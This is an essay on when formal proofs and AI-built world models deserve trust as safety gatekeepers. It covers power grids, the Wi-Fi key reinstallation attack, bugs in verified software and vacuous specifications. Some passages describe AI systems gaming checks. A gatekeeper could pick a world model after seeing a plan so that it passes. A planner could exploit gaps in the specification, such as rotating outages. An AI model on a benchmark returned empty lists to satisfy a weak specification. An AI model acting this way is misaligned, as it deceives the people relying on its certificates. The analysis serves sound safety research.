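Both camps agree that authority is limited to a domain, which raises the question of what a certificate covers. Hardwig's longest example is a particle physics experiment reported in a paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Five groups then searched millions of pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. No single author could have done the experiment, and many would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. In the pattern Hardwig describes, one person knows that *m*, and a colleague knows that this person knows it. The colleague also knows for herself that if *m*, then *o*, so she can know that *o* without having any evidence for *m*.

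A verifier shows only that the certified bound holds if the assumptions are adequate. Somebody else has to know that they are adequate. By Hardwig's rule, the chain of deference has to end with a person who holds the evidence for this, perhaps an engineer who has compared the model with decades of records. Without such a person, the operator can have excellent reasons to trust the verifier and still lack good reason to believe that the bound holds.

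A checked proof has about as much authority as anything can have on whether its conclusion follows from its premises. The operator knows nothing that bears on whether line 40,000 follows from the lines above it, so it makes no difference whether she replaces her own reasons with the verdict or weighs them against it. But the proof has no authority on whether its premises fit the world. If someone loaded another country's demand records by mistake, the checker would apply the same rules and could still accept the proof.

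Engineers do sometimes learn about their premises from formal work, mostly when the result is strange. For example, a proof that a power grid can run safely with no reserve would show that something in the model is wrong. But usually only the people who build the model learn this, not the grid's operator.

Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who returns from a day off and has time for only a few words with a colleague. The colleague tells her that a patient has pancreatic cancer but says nothing about the scans, and Matilda gives the patient the diagnosis. Lackey allows that Matilda may know it is true, but argues that she is in no position to assert it as his doctor, because she couldn't answer a single question about it. An operator who relies on a green light to tell a minister that tomorrow's plan is safe is in the same position. The operator would do better to add that the verdict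 assumes no sabotage and a working weather feed.

### Whether proofs of programs earn belief

Many computer scientists once doubted that formal proofs deserved much authority even on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that proofs about programs would never play the part in computing that proofs play in mathematics. They held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another and use the result in their own work. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, quotes their remark that of the hundreds of thousands of theorems published each year, "only a tiny fraction" come to be understood and believed by any sizable group of mathematicians.

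A proof that a program is correct tends to be long and dull, and few people would want to read it, let alone build on it. De Millo and colleagues also doubted that verification could cope with real programs, which change constantly, have very complicated specifications, and can behave differently after a small edit. An earlier conference version, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, said more bluntly that verification, as many computer scientists saw it, was "bound to fail in its primary purpose".

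The paper persuaded at least one manager, Pomerantz, who wrote from a company in Philadelphia in *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He said it was the first article he had enjoyed in the journal since joining its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, in 1973. He found it useful because it explained why he should not look for formal proofs of his firm's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport was more critical. In a summary of his own reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he writes that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. His main complaint is that it offered readers a choice between sensible engineering that ignored verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive proponents advocated, though he concedes there were quite a few of those.

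Nobody has to read a machine-checked proof to check it. Mathematicians need a social process partly because human readers make mistakes, get bored and skip steps. Many people can read a short proof checker closely, and anyone who has the proof file, or certificate, can rerun the check on different hardware or with a checker that somebody else wrote. The community can then focus on one small program the scrutiny it once had to spread over every proof. This only works if the verdict comes with its certificate. An operator who receives only the verdict cannot rerun the check and has to trust whoever says it succeeded.

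Frequent change is also less of an obstacle than it was in 1979 if an AI system can produce a new proof every evening. The objection about specifications holds up better. When mathematicians use a theorem for years, they find out whether its definitions capture what they meant, as well as whether the proof is valid. Rerunning a checker doesn't test whether the definition of a blackout captures what was meant. De Millo and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about the inference, but they had a point about the premises, which people still need to read, argue over and try on cases that weren't considered when the premises were written.

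### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Under the gatekeeper proposals, AI systems would help write world models as well as proofs, so deciding whether to defer on the premises will increasingly mean deciding whether to defer to AI. Philosophers disagree on whether a machine can be an epistemic authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high predictive accuracy is enough and claims that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language models cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held to account. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a related problem for research. On the standard account, scientists who depend on work they can't inspect must trust its makers, and they can trust only agents who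 are accountable for what they do, which opaque AI systems are not.

These arguments have little force against relying on a proof checker, which nobody needs to hold to account because anyone can rerun the check. They have more force against relying on an AI that builds the world model, because the operator can't repeat the judgement that station failures are independent. If Mizrahi and Koskinen are right, a named engineer has to adopt that judgement and answer for it. That requirement is reasonable, but an engineer who signs without understanding the model is also relying on the AI, and that reliance still has to be justified by evidence.

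Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues by contrast that some narrow systems, such as well-validated tools for reading medical scans, come close to having authority, if authority means being reliably better placed to judge. But he rejects the view that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons, and thinks the old objections to replacement become stronger when the authority is a machine. A good record may lead users to assume that the system already accounts for what they know. An AI system may also make mistakes without the hesitation or self-contradiction that often shows a person is out of her depth.

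His own proposal is to defer by default and to withhold deference on any of four grounds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The frozen thermometer falls under the last of these. Lange calls this a total-evidence view, but in practice it is a default with exceptions. It requires less weighing of evidence than Lackey's view, so it is easier to use on a night shift. It also depends heavily on what counts as "validated". Lange asks for sustained accuracy in the domain and continuing checks on reliability, and he thinks few current AI systems would pass.

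### What record would earn authority on the premises

A gatekeeper that builds its own world model could in principle earn authority for that model. Raz's condition, applied here, is that the operator must do better by relying on the gatekeeper's model than on her own or her engineers'. A record free of blackouts is weak evidence of that, but the model also makes thousands of smaller predictions about hourly demand, station failures and the load on each line. People can check each one against what happened and compare its accuracy with that of the engineers' forecasts.

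Suppose the system gives a range for each day's peak demand and claims that the true figure will fall inside it 99% of the time. Over 300 days it should miss about three times. If the claim is true and misses on different days are unrelated, the chance of 12 or more misses is less than one in 10,000, so 12 misses would be a strong reason not to defer to the system about demand. Three misses would be encouraging. If the system also forecast demand better than the engineers, season after season, it would deserve deference on days like those in the record.

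The certificate, though, depends on days unlike those in the record. Testing a 99.9% range equally well takes 3,000 days, or more than eight years, and a one-in-a-million bound depends on combinations of failures that may never have happened on that grid. Pooling records from a hundred similar grids would help, but neighbouring grids share the same cold spells, so the pooled records wouldn't provide a hundred times the evidence. A system would therefore earn authority on some premises sooner than on others. It might earn it first on demand in ordinary weather, then on turbine failure rates within a few years, and on how households respond to a new kind of tariff only after somebody has tried one.

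A model's fit to past records counts in its favour only if someone fixed the model before the plan arrived, or if the plan has to pass in every model the data haven't ruled out. Suppose 100 world models fit the records equally well and tomorrow's plan meets the limit in only one of them. A system that can choose its model after seeing the plan could pick that one and issue a formally valid certificate. This could happen without bad intent if the system searches through the models and stops at the first one in which the plan passes.

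Human modellers have no record in the rare cases either. If neither the gatekeeper nor the engineers have earned authority there, the operator can only treat both as advisers. Lackey's account suggests judging them by how clearly they explain the matter and whether they respond to objections, which the operator can do without knowing which is more reliable. This may be a fair guide with human experts, but it is riskier with an AI system, which could be very good at explaining a model that is wrong. The operator would learn more by asking the system which observations over the coming month would show that the model is wrong, and then watching for them.

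## Errors in the world model and in what the proof leaves out

The operator can ask which observations would show that her gatekeeper's world model is wrong, but she will get useful answers only about things the model contains, such as demand or turbine failures. Her 1% doubt has to cover effects that nobody put into the model, changes in the world since engineers built it, and faults in the trusted base. The best-documented cases of these problems come from software, because people have been deploying and attacking verified programs for well over a decade.

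### A step that the model left out

Almost every home and office Wi-Fi network of the 2010s relied on the WPA2 security standard. When a phone joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, the box that provides the Wi-Fi. This handshake confirms that both sides know the same secret, usually derived from the password, and gives them a fresh key to encrypt what they send next. Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proved in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005) that the handshake keeps the key secret from outsiders and that each side can be sure whom it is talking to.

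Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) that someone within radio range could still decrypt some of the traffic and, on some networks, forge it. WPA2 encrypts each packet using the key and a counter, and the encryption is safe only if no counter value repeats under the same key. An attacker could interfere with the handshake to make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset the counter. The weakness was in the standard, so even devices that followed it correctly were vulnerable.

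The attack contradicts nothing in the 2005 proof, as Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out. The key stays secret throughout, and nobody impersonates the phone or the access point during the handshake. But the model behind the proof ended when the two sides had agreed on a key. It had no step in which a device starts using the key, so it could not represent a device doing so twice. (One could also blame the specification, which did not mention the privacy of the traffic. But nobody could have stated that property in a model without any traffic.)

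In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger modelled WPA2 in much more detail, including key installation and the counters, and proved that the corrected protocol resists these attacks. Engineers often make a model more cautious by assuming a failure rate ten times higher, for example, but that kind of change would not have helped here because the earlier model left out the relevant step. The 2020 proof deserves more trust than the earlier one, though the three researchers had the advantage of knowing what to look for.

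A grid model could have the same kind of gap. It might represent every line and power station but leave out the protective software that cuts a wind farm's output after several voltage dips in quick succession. A storm could then cut the output of many wind farms at once without damaging any of them. Something close to this contributed to the statewide blackout in South Australia in September 2016, and the market operator had not known about the software's settings.

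### A model that was right when engineers built it

Suppose engineers fit the grid's demand model to ten years of records, in which households switch things on at different times. Then 200,000 homes install batteries that all start charging at midnight, when the cheap tariff begins. At 5 kilowatts each, they add 1,000 megawatts of demand within moments, about the output of a large power station. The model's ranges covered every evening on record, but on none of those evenings did so many devices switch on at once.

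Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier certifies it again. The grid's gatekeeper already does this every evening. But recertifying the system doesn't update the model, so if nobody has revised the model for five years, the new proof is about the grid as it was five years ago.

Software changes often, and a proof about a program covers only one version of it. After editing even a single line, a programmer needs a new proof, or at least a check that the old one still holds.

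The world can also change because somebody learns something. Before the key reinstallation attack on Wi-Fi was published in October 2017, a network's owner was in little danger from it if no attacker had thought of it. Afterwards, the same network with the same devices was in more danger until somebody installed the patches. A turbine's failure rate, by contrast, does not rise because a paper describes how turbines fail. So if a specification covers sabotage, the model has to make assumptions about what attackers know, and those can suddenly become outdated.

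### Faults underneath the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, which keep data consistent across several computers. Each had machine-checked proofs that it would do so under stated conditions. By reading code and running tests, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

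Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right in such systems, but found none. Eleven of the bugs they did find were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. One of Chapar's bugs came from an assumption that the network would never deliver a message twice, which real networks sometimes do. Three other bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools, where a fault could let an incorrect program pass. The three systems were prototypes, so commercial products with more users might have fewer bugs of this sort.

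A more recent case involves lean-zip, a new version of zlib, the widely used data compression format and library. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In April 2026 a researcher spent a weekend trying to break lean-zip and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He gave the code to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, along with fuzzers, which are programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on learning that the code was verified.

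Sixteen fuzzers ran about 106 million tests on lean-zip in 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, which is remarkable for software of this kind, but they did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. When a program asked for an extremely large block of memory, the runtime could reserve far too little, and the program's data would then overwrite adjacent memory. Every version of Lean up to then had the flaw. The theorem about compression was still true, but it described lean-zip as a mathematical object, and its proof assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

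The fuzzers also found that a small malicious file could crash the lean-zip module that opens archives. The researcher introduces the code he tested as "purely the verified code" and only later explains that nobody had proved any theorems about this module. If a specialist writing one article can lose track of where the proof stops, users of the software have little chance of keeping track.

Customers of commercial software can have the same difficulty. In February 2026, the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software reported five flaws in cryptographic libraries that Cryspen presented as verified, including a missing check that the relevant standard requires. According to *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026), Cryspen blocked the consultancy's account, accused it of bad faith, and a week later published a long response about formal verification. This is only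 one side's account of the dispute. But a customer who had read only the word "verified" could not have judged whether the missing check contradicted the claim.

### How seL4 states its assumptions

The developers of seL4, the operating-system kernel that ARIA cited as an example of how much labour proofs once took, are unusually clear about their assumptions. A kernel is the core program that controls what all other programs can do. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, and later proofs show that it keeps programs from interfering with one another. These proofs hold if the hardware behaves as described, the specification matches what users expect, and the proof checker is correct. The developers also list narrower exclusions, such as some start-up code, and devices that can write to memory without going through the processor. Their proof that programs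 can't leak secrets to one another doesn't cover timing leaks, where one program infers something from how long another takes.

In trials for DARPA, the US military's research agency, professional hackers started with access to one compartment of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which ran on seL4. They could not get from there into the flight controls. This is much better evidence than a proof alone, because the hackers could also attack the proof's assumptions.

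The assumption about hardware eventually failed. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many processors read memory that the hardware was supposed to protect. On those processors seL4 was vulnerable, and its developers had to add a workaround, although no step of the proof was wrong. Because they had listed the hardware as an assumption, anyone who had read the list could tell which guarantee was in doubt.

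Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that peer review and years of use by other researchers supported people's trust in seL4 and in CompCert, a verified compiler, although both still had bugs. AI has made verified software so much more common that few new proofs will get the same scrutiny. He would like people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the verified properties and everything the proof assumes.

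### What Anthropic proved about 123 libraries

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem published results from verifying software with Claude. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Compiled code is the machine instructions that a compiler produces from what programmers write. Keles points out that a proof about compiled code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, which matters because compilers have many bugs.

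The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test runs part of a library on many inputs and watches for crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and then wrote the proofs, which a separate program, Rocq, checked. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem establishes that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes.

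*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its title, while Keles puts it at a billion lines. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) credits the seL4 project with 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years of work, though ARIA cites 27 person-years. Even at 180 million lines, Claude wrote about 900 times as much. Nobody has to read Claude's proofs because Rocq checks them, which makes Anthropic's stake in the result less worrying than it would be in an ordinary test of its own product.

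Claude also found real bugs while trying to prove that there were none. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers had missed such bugs for years. Claude repaired the bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs.

Anthropic's researchers list several limitations, as RBC-Ukraine reports:

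- The work covers only programs that do one thing at a time ("single-threaded") and carry all their supporting code with them ("statically linked").
- The programs use the instruction set of RISC-V, one family of processors, and run in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system.
- Each guarantee extends only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in its own proof, so the verified software may still have bugs.

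Most phones and servers use other families of processors, so Claude's proofs don't cover the compiled code that runs on them. A bug in the library's source would often appear in both the proved code and the phone version, so the proofs are still evidence about the phone version. But the compiler has to be trusted again there, and the phone may run several threads or call the library in ways the fuzz test never did. A library that decodes every image into the wrong picture without crashing would also pass verification.

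The remaining trust rests on the models of the processor and of Linux, which Keles thinks need validation of their own. For a verification project that used Lean, the Ethereum Foundation lists the official RISC-V specification among the things it has to trust, along with Lean's logic and the program that checks proofs. It also mentions a less obvious risk, a bug in the program that translates human-readable statements into the checker's language. Such a bug could not make the checker accept a false statement, but it could lead the checker to approve a valid proof of a statement other than the intended one. These lists are short, and the things on them are stable, testable and used by thousands of engineers. A gatekeeper for a power grid would have to trust models of weather, customers and saboteurs.

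### Whether guarantees can reach the physical world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such a list is out of reach. He was responding to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and to an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which called provably safe systems the only path to controllable advanced AI. He points out that no physical system comes with a proof of how it will behave in the world, although such proofs would be worth a lot of money. Engineers used formal methods on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program was free of certain kinds of internal fault, not that the rover would land safely. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

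He also objects that the AI risks people worry about most involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a good model, nobody could collect the starting data it needs. He thinks AI will help with proofs, but won't help with the modelling until it is far beyond human experts. The owner of a machine that comes with a proof also can't easily tell whether the proof applies to that machine or only to its design.

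Nora Ammann, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and later became director of ARIA's programme, replied in early 2025. Her main answer is to use ranges, as the grid model does. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is right if the temperature is 20, and that may be all a safety proof needs. Such a model doesn't need complete data on the starting conditions either. Her example of how much detail a model can leave out is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose simulator used three extra springs to represent the bat's soft rubber. The robot beat every beginner it played and about half of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones. Ammann acknowledges that nobody had certified how much the springs might differ from real rubber.

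Ammann also argues that a proof may only have to cover a short period ahead. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system with a simpler, trusted one as backup. The verifier only has to show that the next couple of steps will leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover it, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. The model then has to be accurate over a shorter period, though it still has to be right about which states are recoverable.

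This refutes Dickson's claim that guarantees need precise simulation and complete data. A grid operator doesn't need to know about every kettle to bound the demand for electricity. But he is still right that the guarantee depends on the model, and Ammann doesn't deny it. A proof can assume that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, but the evidence for that assumption has to come from thermometers. Her reply also doesn't resolve a difficulty raised by the Wi-Fi case. Modellers can deliberately leave a quantity vague when they know they are uncertain about it, but the 2005 proof didn't protect people because it left out a step.

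The two also disagree about biology. Dickson says that checking whether a DNA sequence could be harmful would mean simulating its effects on an entire body for years. Ammann replies that guaranteeing a virus can't infect people only requires checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, by modelling a tiny patch of the cell's surface. Being this cautious would block some useful gene therapies. Her method is far more practical than simulating a body, though nobody had built it when she wrote. It also leaves out a case Dickson included, sequences that someone inserts into human cells directly. If a DNA-synthesis machine carried a certificate based on her method, "safe" would mean "can't enter a cell by the routes checked".

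Ammann agrees that the approach has limits. She doesn't think it suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She also limits it to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A system that can do this could act through effects that nobody had thought to put into the model. Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original paper, objects that advocates cite well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but frontier AI to argue that it is important. This is fair criticism of the advocacy, but the grids, supply chains and critical software that Ammann emphasises would be worth protecting even if the approach went no further.

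Events have since weakened some of Dickson's other points. The 123 libraries show that AI can produce proofs on a scale that looked remote in 2024, though he had expected progress there. That project also modelled a processor and an operating system that already had detailed documentation. Ammann suggested using cryptographic methods and tamper-resistant hardware to establish whether a proof belongs to the system in use, and a prototype now exists for one case. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. A user could then check that the AI system answering them is the one that was evaluated.

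Producing replies with FlashProve proofs takes about 72 times as much work per graphics processor as producing them without. Anthropic warns that the paper, the formal version of the protocol and the code that runs may not match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The tool proves where a reply came from but nothing about whether the reply is safe. Dickson's point still applies to physical machines, because somebody has to inspect them.

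### Which errors appear before the harm

The errors that appear first, and that checks during operation can catch, are those in quantities the model forecasts every day. If home batteries move peak demand to midnight, the forecasts will be far off on the first night, and anyone who compares them with the meter readings will notice. Slow changes take longer to show, but the forecast errors grow over time.

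Faults in the trusted base often stay hidden because ordinary inputs don't trigger them. People could have compressed files with lean-zip for years without hitting the flaw in the runtime. But testers who know what a proof assumes can find such faults quickly and without harming anybody. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests the boundaries between verified and unverified code, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. The weekend's work on lean-zip took little more than computing time.

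An effect that is missing from the model can go unnoticed much longer. A phone that reinstalled its Wi-Fi key kept working normally, so its owner saw nothing wrong. The flaw had been in the standard since 2004, and checking the 2005 proof would not have revealed it. Vanhoef has said he found it while reading an operating system's Wi-Fi code and wondering what would happen if the line that installs the key ran twice. He couldn't tell whether anyone had already used it against people.

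An AI planner can make a silent error more dangerous by searching for cheap plans. Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans the gatekeeper would certify is unsafe because it relies on wind farms that would drop out in a storm, and these plans are the cheapest because they buy the least reserve. An operator who picked a certified plan at random would rarely get an unsafe one, but a planner that compares 10,000 certified plans and submits the cheapest will almost certainly choose one, and will do so again the next evening. The operator will see lower costs and no blackouts until the first bad storm.

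## Errors in the specification and proofs that prove little

A planner that searches for cheap plans can exploit a gap in the safety specification as easily as one in the world model. The grid's specification defines a blackout as a loss of supply to more than 100,000 homes for more than an hour. Suppose that on a tight winter evening the planner cuts off 200,000 homes for 55 minutes, then a different 200,000, and so on until midnight. No home loses power for more than an hour, so on one reading of the definition there is no blackout. The verifier could correctly prove that the plan meets the specification on that reading, even with a perfect world model. The engineers who wrote the definition were thinking of storm damage and didn't account for outages that rotate between homes.

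### What a specification has to rule out

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between intention and specification by comparing the set of input-output pairs that the person requesting a program would accept with the set that the specification accepts. The specification is faithful if the two sets are the same. If it accepts a pair the person would reject, a verifier may certify a faulty program. If it rejects a pair the person would accept, a correct program may fail to verify.

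One example is a routine that finds the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is in second place. A specification that asks only for a place containing a 20 would also accept the fourth. Another faulty specification requires every number in the list to be larger than the one before. This excludes the list above, so a routine verified against it could do anything when given that list. For this reason, *VerusEval* (2026), a method for testing specifications, gives credit for rejecting a wrong output only if the specification admits the input.

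When a specification for the power grid is too strict, it leads to refusals, and whoever has to pay for the extra reserve will probably ask why. Nobody has a reason to ask when the specification is too weak, because it leads to certificates instead.

### Vacuous proofs

A vacuous proof is a valid proof of a statement so weak that it establishes little or nothing about the intended requirement. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that returns the largest number in a list, but specifies only that the result must not be negative. A routine that always returns 0 meets this specification, so a verifier will accept it, even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. The specification is also too strict, because it rules out the right answer for the list −4, −2, which is −2.

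An adequate specification for a routine that finds the largest number in a list must require that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. A routine could meet the first condition alone by returning whichever number comes first, and the second alone by returning a number bigger than any in the list. The list also has to be non-empty.

Small slips can have the same effect in specifications that look thorough. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification required the result to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number was in the original list and appeared once in the result. An AI model satisfied this by returning an empty list every time. The empty list meets the second condition because no number is in it and no number appears in it once.

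A proof can also be vacuous because its assumptions contradict each other, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) gave an AI translator called Kimina a deliberately false step of algebra, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). Kimina translated it into the language of the Lean proof checker, but made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became a provable theorem.

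Contradictory assumptions can be hard to spot by reading. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of an entry in an online reference work on mathematical functions. A check that translated the formal version back into ordinary language and compared it with the original rated it faithful. Only a review of the proof revealed that two of the assumptions could not both hold.

The same thing could happen on the grid. Suppose one file sets tomorrow's total demand below 40 gigawatts, and another sets demand in the northern region alone at 45. No day fits both, so every plan is safe on every day that the model allows, and the gatekeeper would certify any plan.

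### Three questions about a verified program

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that the word "verified" runs together three questions about AI-written code:

- Did the verifier accept the program?
- Does the proof refer to the specification?
- Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

The team worked with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer can state what a routine's result must satisfy in an "ensures" clause, or postcondition, and can define the conditions themselves in a separate specification file. Under the team's rule, a routine passes if at least one of its postconditions names something that the specification file defines. The check takes under 10 milliseconds. The team wrote it after an audit of its own system, VCG, in which about 27% of the components that the verifier had accepted failed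 the rule.

The researchers then applied the rule to Yue Li and colleagues' 2025 pipeline, which writes a program in Dafny, verifies it, and translates it into Python. They ran the pipeline with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, ten times on each problem in three collections of programming exercises. The easiest collection is HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short problems.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
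|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those accepted: any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of those accepted: a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Of all attempts: passed the ordinary tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

The verifier accepted nearly every program, but about nine in ten of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, it had established that the code was well-formed and would eventually stop, which is worth knowing, but it had not checked whether the answers were right. On LiveCodeBench, 92% of the attempts were verified, but only 55% worked.

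Vempaty and colleagues caution that their check is syntactic and only looks for names. A postcondition saying that the result is twice the input fails the check if it doesn't mention the specification file, even though it may be exactly what the user wanted. A postcondition that names a condition that is always true passes. A missing reference therefore doesn't show that a proof is vacuous.

Li and colleagues also did not design their pipeline to prove full correctness. Their prompt contains a worked example without a postcondition, followed by a list of expected answers. Dafny assumes the program gives those answers while verifying it and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report the results, not the pipeline. They used only Claude, so they can't say how much of the pattern comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

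On HumanEval, more than 92% of the programs with nearly empty proofs passed the tests, so such programs can still be good. Programs with a postcondition passed less often than those without, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval. The team warns against concluding that writing specifications makes programs worse, because the model may have written postconditions mostly for harder problems.

VCG, the team's own pipeline, has separate AI agents write the specification, the program and the proof, and it counts a component as verified only if its proof refers to the specification. The team tested it on two sets of Rust programming exercises. Every component of the fully verified programs had such a proof, but 124 of 1,080 of these programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on the other.

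The researchers say their figures can't show how often a weak specification is to blame, though it is the obvious explanation. The fault could also lie in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code connecting the program to the tests, or the tests themselves.

They also tested the specifications in the second set directly, which gives stronger evidence. A tool turned each postcondition into a small program and ran it on right and wrong answers, and another check compared the conditions on the input with the intended ones. Of the 1,316 programs that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed these checks. The other 781 appeared to be correct and had valid proofs, but their specifications apparently didn't match the requirements. If someone later introduced a bug into one of those programs, it could still pass verification.

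### How well AI models write specifications

The failure rate of AI-written specifications depends a lot on how researchers test them. Agarwal and colleagues used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors can attack each other's solutions with inputs meant to break them. These attacks supplied realistic examples of invalid inputs and wrong answers, which a good specification must reject.

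The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex managed 57.8%, and three open models scored between 21% and 26%. If the tests had included only valid inputs and right answers, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. So on nearly a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted all the valid inputs and right answers in the tests but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong answer.

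Agarwal and colleagues also looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The model solved 153 of them when asked for an ordinary Python program, so it could often write a correct program without being able to state formally what made it correct. When the researchers asked it to judge its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of 191.

Another 2026 study, *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, reports a much lower headline figure. Yang, Li and colleagues asked six models to write specifications for the HumanEval problems in the language of the Rocq proof checker, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed all the tests on 28% of the problems. This figure is easy to misread because the tests required an AI model to prove that each specification accepted the right answers, and the best prover could do this for only 30% of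 the specifications that human experts had written. Most of the models' other failures were syntax errors.

Yang and colleagues also found that no specification that accepted every right answer was proved to accept a wrong one. This is evidence that machine-written specifications are not generally vacuous, at least for short and simple programs. It is not conclusive, because an AI model first judged whether each specification accepted a wrong answer, and they attempted a proof only when it judged that the specification did.

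In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026), models had to supply whatever a verifier for C programs needed to check 303 functions. They preserved the intended behaviour in 91% of the code and 92% of the conditions on inputs and results, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. Poor knowledge of this kind of verifier caused 94% of the errors. These failures are mostly safe, since a function that doesn't verify gets no certificate. The 8% of cases where a model altered the conditions worry me more than the 69% that failed, because a proof about altered conditions establishes a different claim from the intended one.

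Where the specification comes from matters too. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. Most failed verification, as they should. When the verifier would have accepted the faulty program, it was usually because the program's mistake had misled the model, not because the specification was merely too weak. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this was the reason in 82% of such cases. An AI that derived a grid's safety specification from the way operators already run it could similarly turn their bad habits into requirements.

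### Statements that change in translation

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of translation because a textbook theorem usually has one definite meaning. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. A translation "compiles" if Lean accepts it as well-formed, even if its meaning differs from the textbook's. With an agent based on GPT-5.2, 87.2% of the translations compiled, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of all 227 as faithful. Human reviewers checked the 67 that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed 54 as real errors.

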